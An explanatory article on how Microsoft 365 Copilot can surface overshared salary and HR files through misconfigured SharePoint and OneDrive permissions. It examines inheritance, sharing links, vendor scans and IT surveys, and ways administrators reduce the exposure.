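# Workplace AI assistants and overshared documents: how staff come to see salaries and HR files, and how to prevent it

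## What a workplace assistant can read, and why that differs from what was intended

A workplace assistant is an AI system that answers an employee's questions from the employer's own files, email and chats. One example is Microsoft 365 Copilot, which is built into Word, Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs. It draws on the organisation's own Microsoft 365 environment, called its tenant. The tenant contains mailboxes, Teams chats, each person's files in OneDrive, and shared files in SharePoint, where a team or project typically has a site with its own members and document libraries.

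Copilot answers each employee using whatever that employee is allowed to open. In many companies, this includes documents nobody meant them to read, such as a salary list or a draft layoff plan. This problem is usually called oversharing, which means giving more people access to a document than its owner intended or their work requires. Microsoft calls it one of the most common risks organisations face when they deploy Copilot.

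An assistant can show staff overshared documents without malfunctioning. The programmer Simon Willison, commenting on companies that had held back their Copilot rollouts, described a problem caused by AI systems "working exactly as advertised" (Willison (2024), in *Top companies ground Microsoft Copilot over data governance concerns*). Oversharing differs from a software fault, in which the assistant fails to apply a rule that administrators have set. *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* (John, 2026) mentions one such fault, a code error of February 2026 that let Copilot Chat summarise emails labelled confidential. Oversharing also differs from an outside attack, in which someone exploits a flaw in the assistant to get at data, as in the "zero-click" attack on Copilot that researchers described in 2025.

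### One question, from prompt to answer

Suppose an employee in customer support asks Copilot what is happening to her team next year. She may only be thinking of budgets and training days.

Copilot handles the request under her account. It fetches data through Microsoft Graph, the interface programs use to reach data in Microsoft 365. Graph gives programs two kinds of access. With delegated access, a program acts for a signed-in user and can reach only what that user can. With app-only access, it acts under its own identity, with no user present. Microsoft illustrates the difference with a permission called Files.Read.All. A program that holds it on behalf of a user named Tom can read the files Tom can already open: those he created, those colleagues shared with him, and those he can open as a member of a team or group. The app-only permission of the same name lets a program read every file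 in the organisation.

Copilot uses delegated access, so its reach is "always scoped to the signed-in user's permissions", as Microsoft puts it. Two employees who ask the same question get answers drawn from different sets of documents. The concern is how much each employee has permission to read, and the common worry that Copilot "can see everything" is wrong as stated.

Copilot then searches by keyword and with what Microsoft calls a semantic index, which stores text as vectors (lists of numbers) arranged so that passages with similar meanings lie close together. In Microsoft's example, a user looks for an email in which a colleague praised a vendor's design work, and the search also covers related words such as "elated" and "amazed". Similarly, a question about "my team next year" could plausibly bring up a document that mentions only headcount and the support function. One part of the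 index covers text-based SharePoint files across the whole tenant, including Word documents, presentations and PDFs. Another part, specific to each user, covers her mailbox and the documents she has written, commented on or been mentioned in. The ranking of results also depends partly on whom she works with.

The index covers the whole organisation, but an employee's results should include only what she has permission to open. Security trimming removes the rest. Search engines did this long before Copilot. *Restricted Access*, a KMWorld article on the search company Vivísimo's approach, describes two methods. The engine can store with each document a list of the people who may read it, and add a condition to every query that limits results to documents listing the searcher. Or it can check her permission for each hit at the time of the search. Both methods have to hide titles as well as contents,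 because a result headed "merger with Y" reveals the secret even if nobody opens it.

The restructuring plan is removed at this point if it is on a site that only HR can open, but stays in if the site is open to the whole company. Trimming checks only whether the user has access, so it treats a redundancy list the same way as a canteen menu unless the company has added its own labels or blocking rules.

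The material that remains goes to the language model. Retrieving documents and giving them to the model as a basis for its answer is called grounding. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Running Copilot Retrieval Searches with the Microsoft Graph PowerShell SDK* (2026) shows what this material looks like in a hands-on test. The tester signed in as a user, sent a question through an interface that lets other programs use Copilot's retrieval, and asked for at most three hits. Each hit included the file's title, author and date, its sensitivity label (a tag such as "Confidential") if it had one, and extracts of text with relevance scores, which ran from about 0.79 to 0.83 in the printed example. The extracts come to a couple of thousand characters per file. That interface covers SharePoint, OneDrive and connected outside sources, while Copilot itself can also use email and Teams messages. The model therefore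 receives a handful of passages, which Microsoft (2025) calls "permission-trimmed extracts", rather than the company's whole archive.

The model writes a reply, Copilot checks back with Graph and the index for further processing, and the answer appears in the app with citations. The employee in customer support might read that her team is merging with another in March, with a link to the source. She has permission to open that source, so she can read the rest. The information may also no longer be true. Microsoft warns that Copilot can give outdated answers when it works from an earlier version of a file, and an abandoned draft of a reorganisation looks much like a current one.

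Employees can also come across confidential files without prying. John describes a TikTok sketch from December 2026 in which a fictional employee named Brenda asks Copilot to help write her first-quarter goals. Copilot finds a file called "Restructuring Final V3, Don't Share" and suggests that she plan around her job ending in February. The sketch is a joke, but each step is consistent with how Copilot works, provided that Brenda's account had permission to open the file.

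### What the view-permission rule promises

Since Copilot's early days, Microsoft's central assurance has been that it "only surfaces organizational data to which individual users have at least view permissions". The company's more recent training material repeats this older wording almost exactly.

Under this rule, Copilot doesn't widen anyone's access. An employee who can't open the pay file directly can't get at it by asking Copilot. But Copilot relies on the permissions on record, whether or not they are right. Microsoft leaves that part to the customer, and the sentence after the rule tells organisations to use the permission settings in SharePoint and other services so that the right people have the right access. If those settings are wrong, the rule doesn't guarantee confidentiality.

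The rule also sets an upper limit, and Copilot can reach less than the rule allows. Some encrypted files let a person view the text but not extract it, and Microsoft notes that the person can't use Copilot on such a file while it is open in an Office app. According to Microsoft's account of the semantic index, a sharing link that works for everyone in the organisation does not by itself put a file into the tenant-wide index; the file enters a person's own index once that person has followed the link. Copilot can therefore miss a file for most of the people who have permission to open it. If a test of Copilot turns up no overshared files, that is only weak evidence that the tenant's permissions are correct.

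### Two kinds of inheritance

People who discuss Copilot often say that it "inherits permissions", and the phrase causes confusion because SharePoint administrators already use it for something else.

The assistant inherits the user's access, which is also called delegated access. A file inherits the permissions of the folder, library or site above it, unless someone gives it permissions of its own, which administrators call broken inheritance. If a manager saves a pay review in the department's library, the whole department can read it, even though the manager changed no settings.

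The leak happens because the file inherits the permissions of the site where it is stored, and the assistant inherits the access of the person using it. Anyone in the department who asks a suitable question can therefore see the pay review. The mistake is in the file's inherited permissions, and it existed before the company bought an assistant.

A permission records that an account may open a file, but not why, or whether the person who granted access was thinking of that file. People may add a whole group because it is quicker than picking out the four colleagues who need the document. Petri, a trade site for IT administrators, points out that everyone in a Microsoft 365 group, including guests from outside the company, has equal access to a document stored on the group's site, and that people easily forget who is in the group. Membership also changes after the file is saved, so someone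 who joins in June can read what the group stored in March. Petri adds that many organisations moved old file servers into SharePoint without paying much attention to the permissions on the new sites. In most of these cases, someone made a reasonable decision about a site or group without anyone deciding who should be able to read the individual file.

### The effort of looking

Many documents were open to the wrong people, but few of those people read them. Michael Bargury, co-founder and chief technology officer of the security company Zenity, told John in December 2026 that permission systems "were built on an assumption that adding enough friction would deter overly curious humans". An employee could have found the layoff plan by clicking through site after site, but it might have taken days, and hardly anyone tried. AI agents, he said, "don't get frustrated or tired", so they find the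 misconfigured folder that a person would have given up looking for.

Zenity sells monitoring for AI agents, so Bargury has a reason to stress the danger. But Microsoft's own IT department says much the same in *Governance in the age of AI*, an account of how the company prepared for Copilot internally. The department concedes that "the old method of security through obscurity doesn't cut it" once a tool can search an organisation's data almost instantly.

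Bargury probably overstates the case in suggesting that the designers of access controls counted on friction, since on paper those systems enforce exactly what an administrator enters. It seems more likely that organisations came to rely on friction without deciding to, because errors in the settings so rarely had consequences. If so, there is less reason to argue over blame. Petri's *Copilot Didn’t Overshare Your Data. Your Permissions Did* correctly identifies the cause as a failure of data management. The permissions were just as bad the year before the assistant arrived, but the assistant made it easier to find the files they exposed.

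### The same problem before language models

Company search engines had already made overshared files easier to find before AI assistants arrived. The KMWorld article, which doesn't mention AI, explains that a snooper without a search engine has to go through millions of files one by one, while a snooper with one can type "Salary of John Doe". In 2011 Computerworld warned that a search for "salary" could bring up a pay list that someone had saved in the wrong directory. Arnold (2011) quotes the warning with some weariness in *Search and Security*.

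*Enterprise Search Adoption Slowed by Security Concerns* (Eddy, 2014) reports a survey of more than 300 security staff, conducted at two industry conferences in 2014 by Varonis, a company that sells data-protection tools. Of those surveyed, 68 percent said the biggest obstacle to adopting company-wide search was the risk of employees finding files they should not be able to see. Most were not confident that their organisation's existing permissions were accurate. Varonis had a commercial interest in the answer, and conference attendees are not a random sample, but the replies suggest that some organisations were doing without good search partly because bad search hid the mistakes in their permissions.

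The closest precedent is Microsoft's Delve, which reached business customers in 2015. It used records of who worked with whom to suggest documents that a person might find useful, without the person having to search. Microsoft said, as it now says of Copilot, that Delve would never change permissions and that users would see only what they already had permission to see. Delve still "created quite a stir", as Petri recalls, because people saw documents they had not realised were shared. Rumours spread that Delve was ignoring permissions. Petri dismisses them as rubbish and blames poorly controlled SharePoint libraries.

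Portman (2019), in the forum thread *Delve showing documents users do not have access to*, reported that an education organisation had turned Delve off after finding that any member of staff could type in a colleague's name and read confidential files belonging to the two-person HR team. Portman thought Delve was malfunctioning. Others in the thread, looking at similar cases, suspected sharing links that opened a document to the whole organisation by default, in which case Delve was showing staff only files they had permission to open. Nobody in the thread confirmed this, and the two explanations would look the same to an employee.

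Copilot also makes overshared documents easier to find. A keyword search works best when the user can guess a document's wording, and while "salary" is easy to guess, the code name of a reorganisation isn't. With Copilot, staff can ask a question in ordinary language without guessing the wording or even knowing that the document exists. *A closer look at Work IQ* (Patton, 2026) describes new retrieval skills that Microsoft is developing for complex queries that refer to "vague and hard-to-find archived information". These help people find old contracts, but they also make a forgotten pay file on an open site easier to find.

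Copilot's summaries also save people the work of opening a file and finding the relevant line, which they still had to do when Delve showed them a title. Copilot can also combine several sources, so an employee may be able to infer that the team is closing from a budget sheet, a meeting note and a calendar entry that each reveal little alone. Trimming checks her access to each source separately, and no permission setting covers what she can infer from all three.

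## Reported cases, scans and surveys

### Accounts from companies and their advisers

Business Insider's *Microsoft's Copilot has an oversharing problem* (2024) reports that some companies switched on Copilot and found that ordinary employees could use it to read HR documents or an executive's inbox. Other companies delayed their rollouts. Slashdot's *Microsoft Copilot Customers Discover It Can Let Them Read HR Documents* (2024) reprints a passage from the article that attributes the problem to careless settings. For example, some IT departments had chosen "allow all" for the company's HR software because selecting individual users was more work.

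The article relies on an unnamed Microsoft employee who knew about the customers' complaints. "All of a sudden Joe Blow can see the CEO's emails," this person said. This is second-hand testimony about an unspecified number of unnamed companies. It still deserves some weight, because the employee worked for the company that sells Copilot and had no obvious reason to criticize it. Microsoft replied that AI had not caused these governance problems, which addresses blame but does not refute the reported exposures. It also released new tools and a guide for customers with the same problem. Marc Benioff, who drew attention to the story, runs Salesforce, which sells its own AI agents.

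The exposure of the HR documents is easier to explain than that of the inbox, since anyone in the company can read a file on a site that is open to everyone. Under the view-permission rule, Joe Blow must already have had access to the chief executive's mailbox, or to copies of the messages stored somewhere less private. In the remark, the employee doesn't explain how Joe Blow got that access.

The article also claims that overshared files caused little trouble before Copilot, because ordinary staff had no tool for finding them. A Slashdot commenter doubted this, since people who had read the chief executive's email would be unlikely to have mentioned it. An employee who learns a colleague's salary through Copilot also has good reason to keep quiet, so a shortage of reported cases is poor evidence that cases are rare.

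A few months before that article, Jack Berkowitz, chief data officer of Securiti, a company that sells data-governance software, had asked more than twenty chief data officers in New York City about Copilot. About half had paused it or restricted it considerably, according to the Dutch trade publication Computable, which warns that the sample was small. Berkowitz may well have known many of them through work. Willison quotes his complaint that Copilot summarises information "that maybe people technically have access to but shouldn't have access to". The survey counted decisions to limit Copilot, not leaks, and it is unclear whether the officers had seen Copilot reveal such information or only feared that it would.

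Dennis Xu, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, gave a more specific example at a security conference in Sydney in March 2026. In his example, recounted in Briefly's *Gartner suggests Friday afternoon Copilot ban*, a worker asks Copilot about organisational changes and the response includes a confidential document about an imminent reorganisation. Xu called this "not a net new risk, but a known risk amplified by AI". He spent 20 of his 30 minutes on Copilot's exposure of sensitive data, according to Futurism, although the press gave more attention to his half-joking proposal to ban Copilot on Friday afternoons. Xu may have had a client in mind, but the example looks like an illustration because the accounts of his talk give no employer or date.

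The TikTok sketch about Brenda is fiction. Kyler Cheatham, co-founder of a technology advisory firm, posted it and played both parts. The article in which John describes the sketch also quotes Michael Bargury of Zenity, who reports "many cases" of agents giving staff important information that was not meant for them. Bargury is well placed to have seen such cases, but he names no firm and gives no number. He also speaks of agents in general, which could include systems that companies built themselves, with permissions very different from Copilot's. Zenity also has a commercial interest in the claim, having raised $125 million that August to police such agents.

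None of these accounts names an employer whose staff read a file they should not have seen, or cites a regulator's finding or a public-sector pilot that documents such a case. This may be as much because companies keep such cases quiet as because they are rare. A company that discovers its pay files were open to everyone can close the site and say nothing, and it has little to gain from telling a journalist.

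The organisations named in the coverage had different problems. Goldman (2025), in *‘Every copilot pilot gets stuck in pilot’*, quotes Scott Holcomb of the consultancy Deloitte, who called the amount of data Copilot holds on people and organisations "immense" and said "we were not comfortable with that". Holcomb described training and guardrails but mentioned no exposure. The US House of Representatives banned congressional staff from using Copilot because, according to Stone (2025) in *2026 Microsoft Copilot Security Concerns Explained*, it feared that House data would leak to unauthorised cloud services. That concern is about data leaving the organisation, not oversharing within it.

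The clearest contrast with oversharing is a fault in Sage Copilot, an assistant made by the accounting-software company Sage and unrelated to Microsoft's Copilot. Sage briefly suspended it in January 2025 because it had shown customers "unrelated business information", some of it belonging to other customers, according to The Register's *Sage Copilot grounded briefly to fix AI misbehavior* (2025). No customer had given another permission to read its accounts. Unlike a company with an open pay file, which has to correct its own settings, Sage's customers had to rely on Sage to repair its product.

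Invented cases can also be mistaken for real ones. Stone, who writes for the data-security company Concentric AI, lists four scenarios under a heading that asks for "real-world examples" of Copilot security risks, but he calls them potential. In the HR scenario, which is plausible but told as a "what if", a manager uses Copilot to compile a report on staff performance, and the report ends up open to the whole department.

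### What scans of real files measure

A scan can count the sensitive files that too many people can open, even in a company where nobody has reported a leak. Security companies run these scans on their customers' systems and publish averages. They also sell software to fix what they find, so they have a reason to prefer broad definitions and large totals.

Concentric AI has published such figures for years and explains its method in its *Data Risk Report Q1 2023* (2023). Its software first sorts documents into about 250 categories, such as offer letters, contracts and tax filings. It then judges which documents are "business-critical", meaning that the organisation should control who gets them. Finally, it compares each document's sharing with that of similar documents. If most of a company's contracts are open only to the legal team and one is open to engineering, the software flags that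 one.

This is a sensible way to look for mistakes, since no fixed rule could determine who should read each of several million files. But the method detects departures from a company's own habits, so it could miss an open pay review in a company that keeps every pay review on an open site. It could also flag a contract that engineers need for their work. The report stresses accuracy but gives no error rate.

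The scan behind that report covered 500 million files from companies in technology, finance, energy and healthcare. It found that 16 percent of business-critical data was overshared and that the average organisation had 802,000 files at risk, figures that people still quote in discussions of Copilot. In 83 percent of cases, the oversharing was inside the company, usually with people or groups outside the proper team. The other 17 percent involved outsiders, whose access has little to do with what an employee can find through Copilot.

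Both figures are older than Copilot for businesses, which Microsoft released in late 2023. The report's cover is dated the first quarter of 2023, but its text calls it the edition for the second half of 2022, and according to a Concentric AI press release, the data came from customers' systems during 2022. The figures therefore show how companies shared files before they had the assistant. They are a fair measure of what it could reach when it was introduced, but not of what it did afterwards. In September 2025, Stone still presented them as the findings of the company's "most recent report".

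Concentric AI's *Data Risk Report 2H 2023* (2024) reports an average of 1.1 million records at risk per organisation, based on a scan of one billion records. It compares this with 802,000 "in 1H 2023", but that figure is from the second half of 2022. Part of the increase arose because the average customer was larger, with 2,501 employees instead of 1,995. The number of files at risk rose by 38 percent per organisation but by only 10 percent per employee, from 402 to 443.

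The 2023 edition reports exactly 160,078 business-critical files open to everyone in the company, the same number as the earlier edition. The volume of data scanned had doubled (the report calls this a 200 percent rise), so someone almost certainly copied the number. Both editions also describe a finance chief who sent the confidential 2023 budget to her personal email so she could work at home, but the account changes from Gmail to Hotmail. This doesn't prove that the main totals are wrong, but it suggests that nobody checked the reports very closely.

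Concentric AI's *Data Risk Report 2H 2025* (2025) states that Copilot accessed an average of almost three million sensitive records per customer between January and June 2025. The company's software observed Copilot in use, so the figure measures use as well as permissions. However, it does not measure oversharing, because the report doesn't separate legitimate requests, such as a payroll clerk asking Copilot about the payroll file, from requests by people who had no work reason to see the file.

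The report also does not define "accessed". It counts a little over 3,000 user interactions with Copilot per organisation, or roughly a thousand sensitive records for each interaction. A normal answer draws on only a handful of passages, so the count must either include many records that no employee saw, perhaps ones Copilot processed while searching, or cover activity that the report does not count as interactions. The 3,000 figure is also surprisingly low. If these customers were about as large as those in the 2023 edition, it amounts to little more than one interaction per employee in six months. Either hardly anyone was using Copilot or the software recorded only part of the use.

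The averages may also be too high because Concentric AI excluded values below 1,000, assuming that customers with such low values had already dealt with those risks. A company with 400 exposed records, for example, would be left out instead of lowering the average. Concentric AI does not state how many customers the report covers, only that they are a "representative set" from six industries.

Press accounts have made the figure of three million accessed records sound more alarming. The same report also says that organisations shared about three million sensitive records with outsiders, which were 55 percent of all the files shared externally. TechRadar's *Microsoft Copilot has access to three million sensitive data records per organization* (2025) mixes up the two figures and applies the 55 percent to the records Copilot accessed. Security Magazine goes further and says that tools such as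 Copilot exposed three million records per organisation, which would mean that people who shouldn't see them had been able to. Help Net Security's *GenAI is exposing sensitive data at scale* has an alarming title but describes the records only as "accessed".

A less quoted figure from the 2025 report is more relevant to pay files and HR records. Of the records that organisations had shared with all staff by link, 57 percent contained sensitive information. In financial services, the share was 71 percent. These are percentages of the linked records, not of all sensitive records, although the report's descriptions of some industries mix up the two. A company might have only a hundred files with such links, 57 of them sensitive, and keep a million others properly closed. Copilot may also miss the linked files for employees who have never opened the link.

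Varonis surveyed security staff in 2014 and found them nervous about company search. Its *2025 State of Data Security Report* (2025) draws on scans of 1,000 organisations, covering nearly ten billion files and other items in cloud storage. In 90 percent of the organisations, Copilot could reach sensitive files that were open to all employees. On average, more than 25,000 folders with sensitive content were open to everyone.

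The 90 percent figure is plausible but doesn't measure severity. A company counts towards it with just one sensitive file on an open site, and few organisations with thousands of staff could rule that out. The average number of folders is more informative, but a few very untidy companies could raise it, and Varonis gives no median. The report lists the industries and countries in its sample but doesn't explain how the organisations came to be included. It ends by offering a free risk assessment. If the sample came from such assessments, it over-represents companies that already suspected a problem.

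The report also estimates that a hypothetical insurance company with 2,000 employees, each entering 20 prompts a day, would have over 200,000 chances a week for sensitive data to be exposed. Those figures give exactly 200,000 prompts in a five-day week, but the estimate counts every prompt as a chance, including requests to shorten an email. Calculating a rate of exposure would require knowing what fraction of prompts bring back a file the person should not see, which none of the scans measures.

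A separate Varonis edition on healthcare found over 48,000 such folders per organisation, almost twice the figure in the main report. It covers only 98 organisations, according to 24x7, and its numbers are not a reliable guide to companies in general.

In July 2026 another security company, Cyera, reported in *Announcing the Copilot Risk Report* (2026) that a typical environment has more than 23,000 sensitive files open to every employee. The company says it has assessed "hundreds" of Microsoft 365 environments, but it doesn't explain what it counts as sensitive or how it determined what is typical. The announcement also advertises a free scan.

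These counts are hard to reconcile. Cyera finds 23,000 files open to everyone, Concentric AI found 160,078, and Varonis finds 25,000 folders, many of which presumably hold more than one file. The companies scanned different customers in different years and defined "sensitive" differently, so none of the numbers is a reliable estimate for a particular organisation. Still, all three companies' scans of large organisations usually find thousands of sensitive files that the whole staff can open.

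In practice, a company would learn more from one scan of its own tenant than from all of these averages.

### What IT staff report in surveys

Surveys can cover events and decisions that scans do not record. Gartner's 2024 survey, whose results are reported by the journalist Finnegan, is the earliest of the four larger ones. The others are CoreView's *Two-thirds of enterprises delay Microsoft Copilot* (2026), Syskit's *State of M365 governance report 2026* (2026) and ShareGate's *The State of Microsoft 365 2026* (2026). These three companies sell tools for managing Microsoft 365.

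| Survey | Who answered | Main answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gartner, in Finnegan | 132 IT leaders, June 2024 | 40% delayed Copilot by three months or more because of oversharing |
| CoreView | 279 IT, security and infrastructure decision-makers, 86% of them in the US; published July 2026 | 66% delayed or cancelled Copilot; 73% worry that AI is already surfacing sensitive information |
| Syskit | 327 IT and security decision-makers at organisations with 500 or more staff, US and UK, May to July 2026 | 58% say confidential content is open to the wrong departments |
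| ShareGate | 851 IT and security leaders in North America and Europe, March 2026 | 29% say AI has surfaced data it should not have had access to |

Gartner asked the more precise question about delay, because it specified a minimum of three months and asked about oversharing in particular. In the same survey, 64 percent said governance and security risks had taken significant time and resources during deployment. More than a quarter had upgraded their licences to get some of Microsoft's Purview data-protection tools. Gartner sells research and advice, so it has less direct interest in the answer than a company that sells a permissions product.

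CoreView's 66 percent counts a company that delayed Copilot by two weeks the same as one that abandoned it. CoreView and Gartner also asked different questions of different respondents, so the rise from Gartner's 40 percent can't show that worry grew between 2024 and 2026. A delay shows that managers took oversharing seriously, but they could have done so after finding an open pay file or after reading an article about one.

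Press accounts differ on which group the survey's 73 percent describes. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) reports that 73 percent of the organisations that had delayed or cancelled Copilot did so because of this concern. SecurityBrief applies the figure to all respondents. CoreView's own text supports the second reading, because it gives the figure beside the 66 percent without mentioning a narrower group. Some of the confusion may arise because 73 percent also happens to be the share of senior executives who reported a delay or cancellation, compared with 60 percent of managers. SecurityBrief gives the executives' share as 75 percent.

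The gap between executives and managers may exist because the executives worked at different kinds of companies, or because they knew of delays that managers had not heard about. The company's explanation is that senior people see the risks more clearly, but respondents were reporting whether their organisation had delayed Copilot, which does not depend on their rank.

In the survey, 48 percent of organisations that were delaying Copilot were highly concerned about anonymous SharePoint links, which let anyone open a file without signing in, compared with 14 percent of those that had deployed it. This difference is just as hard to interpret, because the organisations that had deployed Copilot may have cleaned up their links first or may never have checked them.

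In a Syskit survey, 76 percent of respondents had deployed or piloted AI tools that use Microsoft 365 data, and 43 percent had completed a thorough review of permissions and oversharing risks before deployment. Both figures appear in an ITWeb article by a reseller that offers such reviews. It isn't clear whether the 43 percent is a share of all respondents or only of those who had deployed something. If it is a share of all respondents, and everyone who completed a review went on to deploy, then about 57 percent of the deployers had done a review. Respondents also judged for themselves whether their reviews were thorough.

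In the survey, 91 percent of respondents were confident that AI would surface only content that users are authorised to see, while 58 percent admitted that departments could open confidential content they should not see. A respondent who understood the view-permission rule could have given both answers, because the authorisations themselves can be wrong. Syskit nevertheless presents the result as misplaced confidence. The 58 percent is probably the better guide to oversharing, because respondents had no obvious reason to exaggerate something so awkward to admit.

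Only ShareGate asked whether an exposure had already happened. Twenty-nine percent of respondents said that AI had surfaced data it should not have had access to, 63 percent reported no such incident, and 8 percent were not sure. The company's press release, *Nearly 1 in 3 Organizations Report AI-Driven Data Exposure Incidents* (2026), says customer records were exposed most often, at 36 percent, with HR records at 30 percent and financial data at 25 percent. These must be shares of the affected organisations, since 36 percent of all respondents would be more than the 29 percent who reported any incident. On that reading, about 9 percent of all respondents, or some 75 organisations, reported that AI had surfaced HR records.

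That is the closest thing to a count of real cases, and it is much more than the press has reported. It is still a loose measure, because the question covers data that the AI should not have had access to, but not who saw it. An administrator who tests Copilot before launch and finds an open salary list could answer yes, and so could a manager whose whole team had read the list. The wording could also cover software faults, and nobody checked the answers against files or logs.

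The 63 percent of ShareGate's respondents who reported no incident may not have known whether one had occurred. In Syskit's survey, 99 percent of organisations had audit logging switched on in Microsoft 365, but only 27 percent actively reviewed the logs with alerts. The two surveys questioned different people, but if ShareGate's respondents were similar, many of those who answered no had not actively reviewed their logs.

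The teams most confident in their governance and permissions reported more incidents than average. ShareGate treats this as a sign of overconfidence. It could be, but these could also be the teams that check what Copilot has been showing people, which would give them both better grounds for confidence and more incidents to report.

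## How documents become open to far more people than intended

Oversharing is rarely malicious. Minasyan (2025), in *Mitigate Oversharing to Govern Microsoft 365 Copilot and Agents*, attributes most of it to configuration and lists five common patterns: sites open to the whole organisation; sharing options that default to everyone; folders and files whose permissions don't match those of their site; sharing with a built-in group called "everyone except external users"; and sites and files without sensitivity labels. Microsoft had published the same list nine months earlier in *From Oversharing to Optimization* (alexpozin, 2024), which blamed "years of content governance debt".

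Administrators also find groups nested inside other groups, access that people keep after changing jobs, and sites whose owners have left. The result is usually called permission sprawl, the build-up over years of grants, links and group memberships that nobody reviews.

### How grants add up

SharePoint lets people set permissions at four levels: the site, the library, the folder and the file. According to Microsoft's *Overview of site permissions in SharePoint Server*, each level inherits its permissions from the one above unless that inheritance is broken. An administrator can break it deliberately, but it also breaks automatically whenever an employee shares a single file. SharePoint copies the file's inherited permissions and adds the new person, and from then on the file has its own permissions list.

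The copied list contains groups rather than individual people, so anyone who later joins the site's Members group can read the file too, even though its inheritance is broken. If an owner adds a new group to the site, that group gets no access to the file. According to Microsoft, removing a user or group from a parent also removes it from everything underneath, including items with their own permissions. A site-level clean-up therefore misses a group that appears only on a single folder.

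An employee may have access to a file through several permissions, and any one of them is enough to open it. Microsoft (2026), in a notice to administrators about a new sharing design, describes effective access as the "most permissive combination" of direct, inherited, group and link permissions. Granting a new permission can add readers but never removes them, so a file shared with the whole company stays open to everyone there even if it is also shared individually with ten named colleagues.

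A file on a site open to all staff therefore stays open to everyone when an employee shares it with one named colleague, though she might think she has made it private. Sharing gives the file a copy of the site's permissions with the colleague's name added, and that copy includes the group that gives everyone else access. The main exception to permissions adding up in this way is a site policy called Restricted Access Control. Ke and Minasyan (2026) explain in *Secure and Govern Microsoft 365 Copilot* that the policy shuts out everyone outside a chosen group, even from files that someone has overshared individually.

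### Opening a site or a folder to all staff

The "Everyone except external users" group contains every internal account in the tenant, and SharePoint updates it automatically. Files become open to this group either when they are on a public site or when someone grants the group access to a particular item.

An employee who sets up a team or project site can make it public, which opens it to everyone in the organisation but not to the internet. This is sensible when the team wants colleagues to drop in, and it saves answering requests for access. According to SharePoint Maven, a website of SharePoint guides, the setting adds the all-staff group to the site's own Members group. Members can normally change files as well as read them, so everyone in the company can too. Copilot can then draw on any file that inherits the site's permissions when it answers any employee. The person who chose "public"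 was probably thinking of the files the project had in its first week, but the setting also covers a staffing budget that someone saves there a year later.

Switching the site to private removes the all-staff group again, but only from the default Members group. In a support article, Microsoft advises customers surprised by this removal to prevent it by putting the all-staff group into a separate permissions group with the same role. If someone has done this, the site can be marked private and still be open to every employee.

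The other route takes only a few clicks. An employee sharing a file or folder enters the group's name instead of a colleague's, and the item becomes visible to the entire organisation, according to Microsoft. Syskit says employees do this because choosing one group is faster than adding 10 or 15 people individually and ensures that everyone who needs the file has access. It is also easier when the person sharing doesn't yet know who will need the file.

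The people who gain access are unlikely to notice. SharePoint sends no invitation email to members of this group, even if the person sharing has ticked the option to send one, according to Microsoft's *Users who are in the "Everyone" or "Everyone except external users" group*. This means no email prompts them to ask why they have been given a confidential file. They may first find out through Copilot. In an example from Petri, a finance analyst has always had access to a bonus spreadsheet but has never looked for it, and receives its contents after asking Copilot for a summary of compensation trends.

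### What a sharing link does

When an employee clicks "Share" and accepts the suggested link, the tenant's default setting determines who can use it, and in many organisations that has been everybody. According to the University of Illinois' *Microsoft 365 Default Sharing Link Change*, the university's default link let anyone in the organisation open a file, and people passed such links around until they reached "an unanticipated audience". The University of Colorado's *Link sharing settings in Microsoft 365* (2024) told staff sharing files with campus employees to change the default, "People in University of Colorado – System", to "People with existing access" by hand. It warned that the wrong setting could overshare a file or lock some recipients out. Broad links appeal to busy people because they still work when a colleague forwards them to someone the sender forgot.

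However, creating a company-wide link, which Microsoft labels "People in your organization", does not make the file appear in search results or available through Copilot. Microsoft states that it doesn't give everyone in the organisation access either. An employee must have the link and activate it, normally by clicking it, before Copilot can use the file for that employee. Microsoft calls this step redemption, and it does not make the file available through Copilot to anyone else.

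*Using Company-wide Sharing Links with Copilot for Microsoft 365* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2024) describes a test of this. The tester wrote a Word document about an imaginary camera, the Bunsen BX7, so that no other source could supply the answer, and shared it with a company-wide link. From a second account, he asked Copilot about the camera and got generic text about digital cameras. After he opened the link and asked again, Copilot used the document and listed it as a source. The test covered only one file and one pair of accounts, but the result matches the documentation.

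According to Microsoft's current documentation, if the sender shares a link from SharePoint or OneDrive on the web, in an Outlook email or in a Teams chat message, Microsoft 365 redeems it automatically for individual recipients, up to a limit of 100. This differs from the article, which says that a link sent by email or Teams chat has no effect until the recipient uses it. Microsoft 365 doesn't redeem links automatically for groups or for messages in Teams channels. A manager who emails a link to forty colleagues by name therefore makes the file findable for all of them, including those who never open the email, whereas if she posts the link in a channel, Copilot can use the file only for the members who click it.

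A "Specific people" link makes a file available through Copilot to everyone on its list, even if they never click the link. It is the most cautious choice for a short list of names, but the list can also include security groups, which IT departments use to manage access for many people together. If the link names a security group of 3,000 employees, all 3,000 can find the file through Copilot. This can expose the file more widely than a company-wide link, which does not make it available through Copilot to anyone if nobody has opened the link.

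Sharing a file directly with "everyone except external users" immediately gives every employee access to it. Nobody has to receive or redeem a sharing link first, so Copilot can find the file for any of them as soon as it is indexed.

Company-wide links are therefore a less convincing explanation of the 2019 complaint that Delve had opened an HR team's files to other staff. If the redemption rule already applied then, the links would have had to reach all those staff. A public site or access granted to the all-staff group would fit better.

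Company-wide links gain readers over time as people forward them by email. Office 365 for IT Pros' *SharePoint Online Clamps Down on Company-Wide Sharing Links* (2026) notes that these links never expire unless the person creating the link or the organisation sets a limit. Microsoft announced a tenant-wide expiry limit only in March 2026, and it does not apply to existing links.

### Exceptions, old grants and missing owners

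Broken inheritance is often harmless and sometimes deliberate. An HR manager may break it to keep a disciplinary file from the rest of the department. Sharing one file with someone outside the team also exposes far less than making that person a member of the site. The danger comes from exceptions that give access to more people than the surrounding site does, such as the folder in a restricted library that, in Petri's words, "somehow has a broader audience than the library itself".

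Site owners seldom find these exceptions. According to Syskit's *Common oversharing scenarios in Microsoft 365*, most try to limit their sites to the people who need them, but they check permissions only for the site or its groups. SharePoint can show a notice on a library's permissions page that some items may have unique permissions, with a link that lists them. A similar notice reports that the site has "limited access users", meaning people who have received an individual item. Microsoft explains that this second notice remains even after the owner has stopped sharing the item. An owner who has investigated a few of these outdated notices might understandably ignore the next. Copilot's search depends on the permissions of the file itself, regardless of who the owner thinks can see the site.

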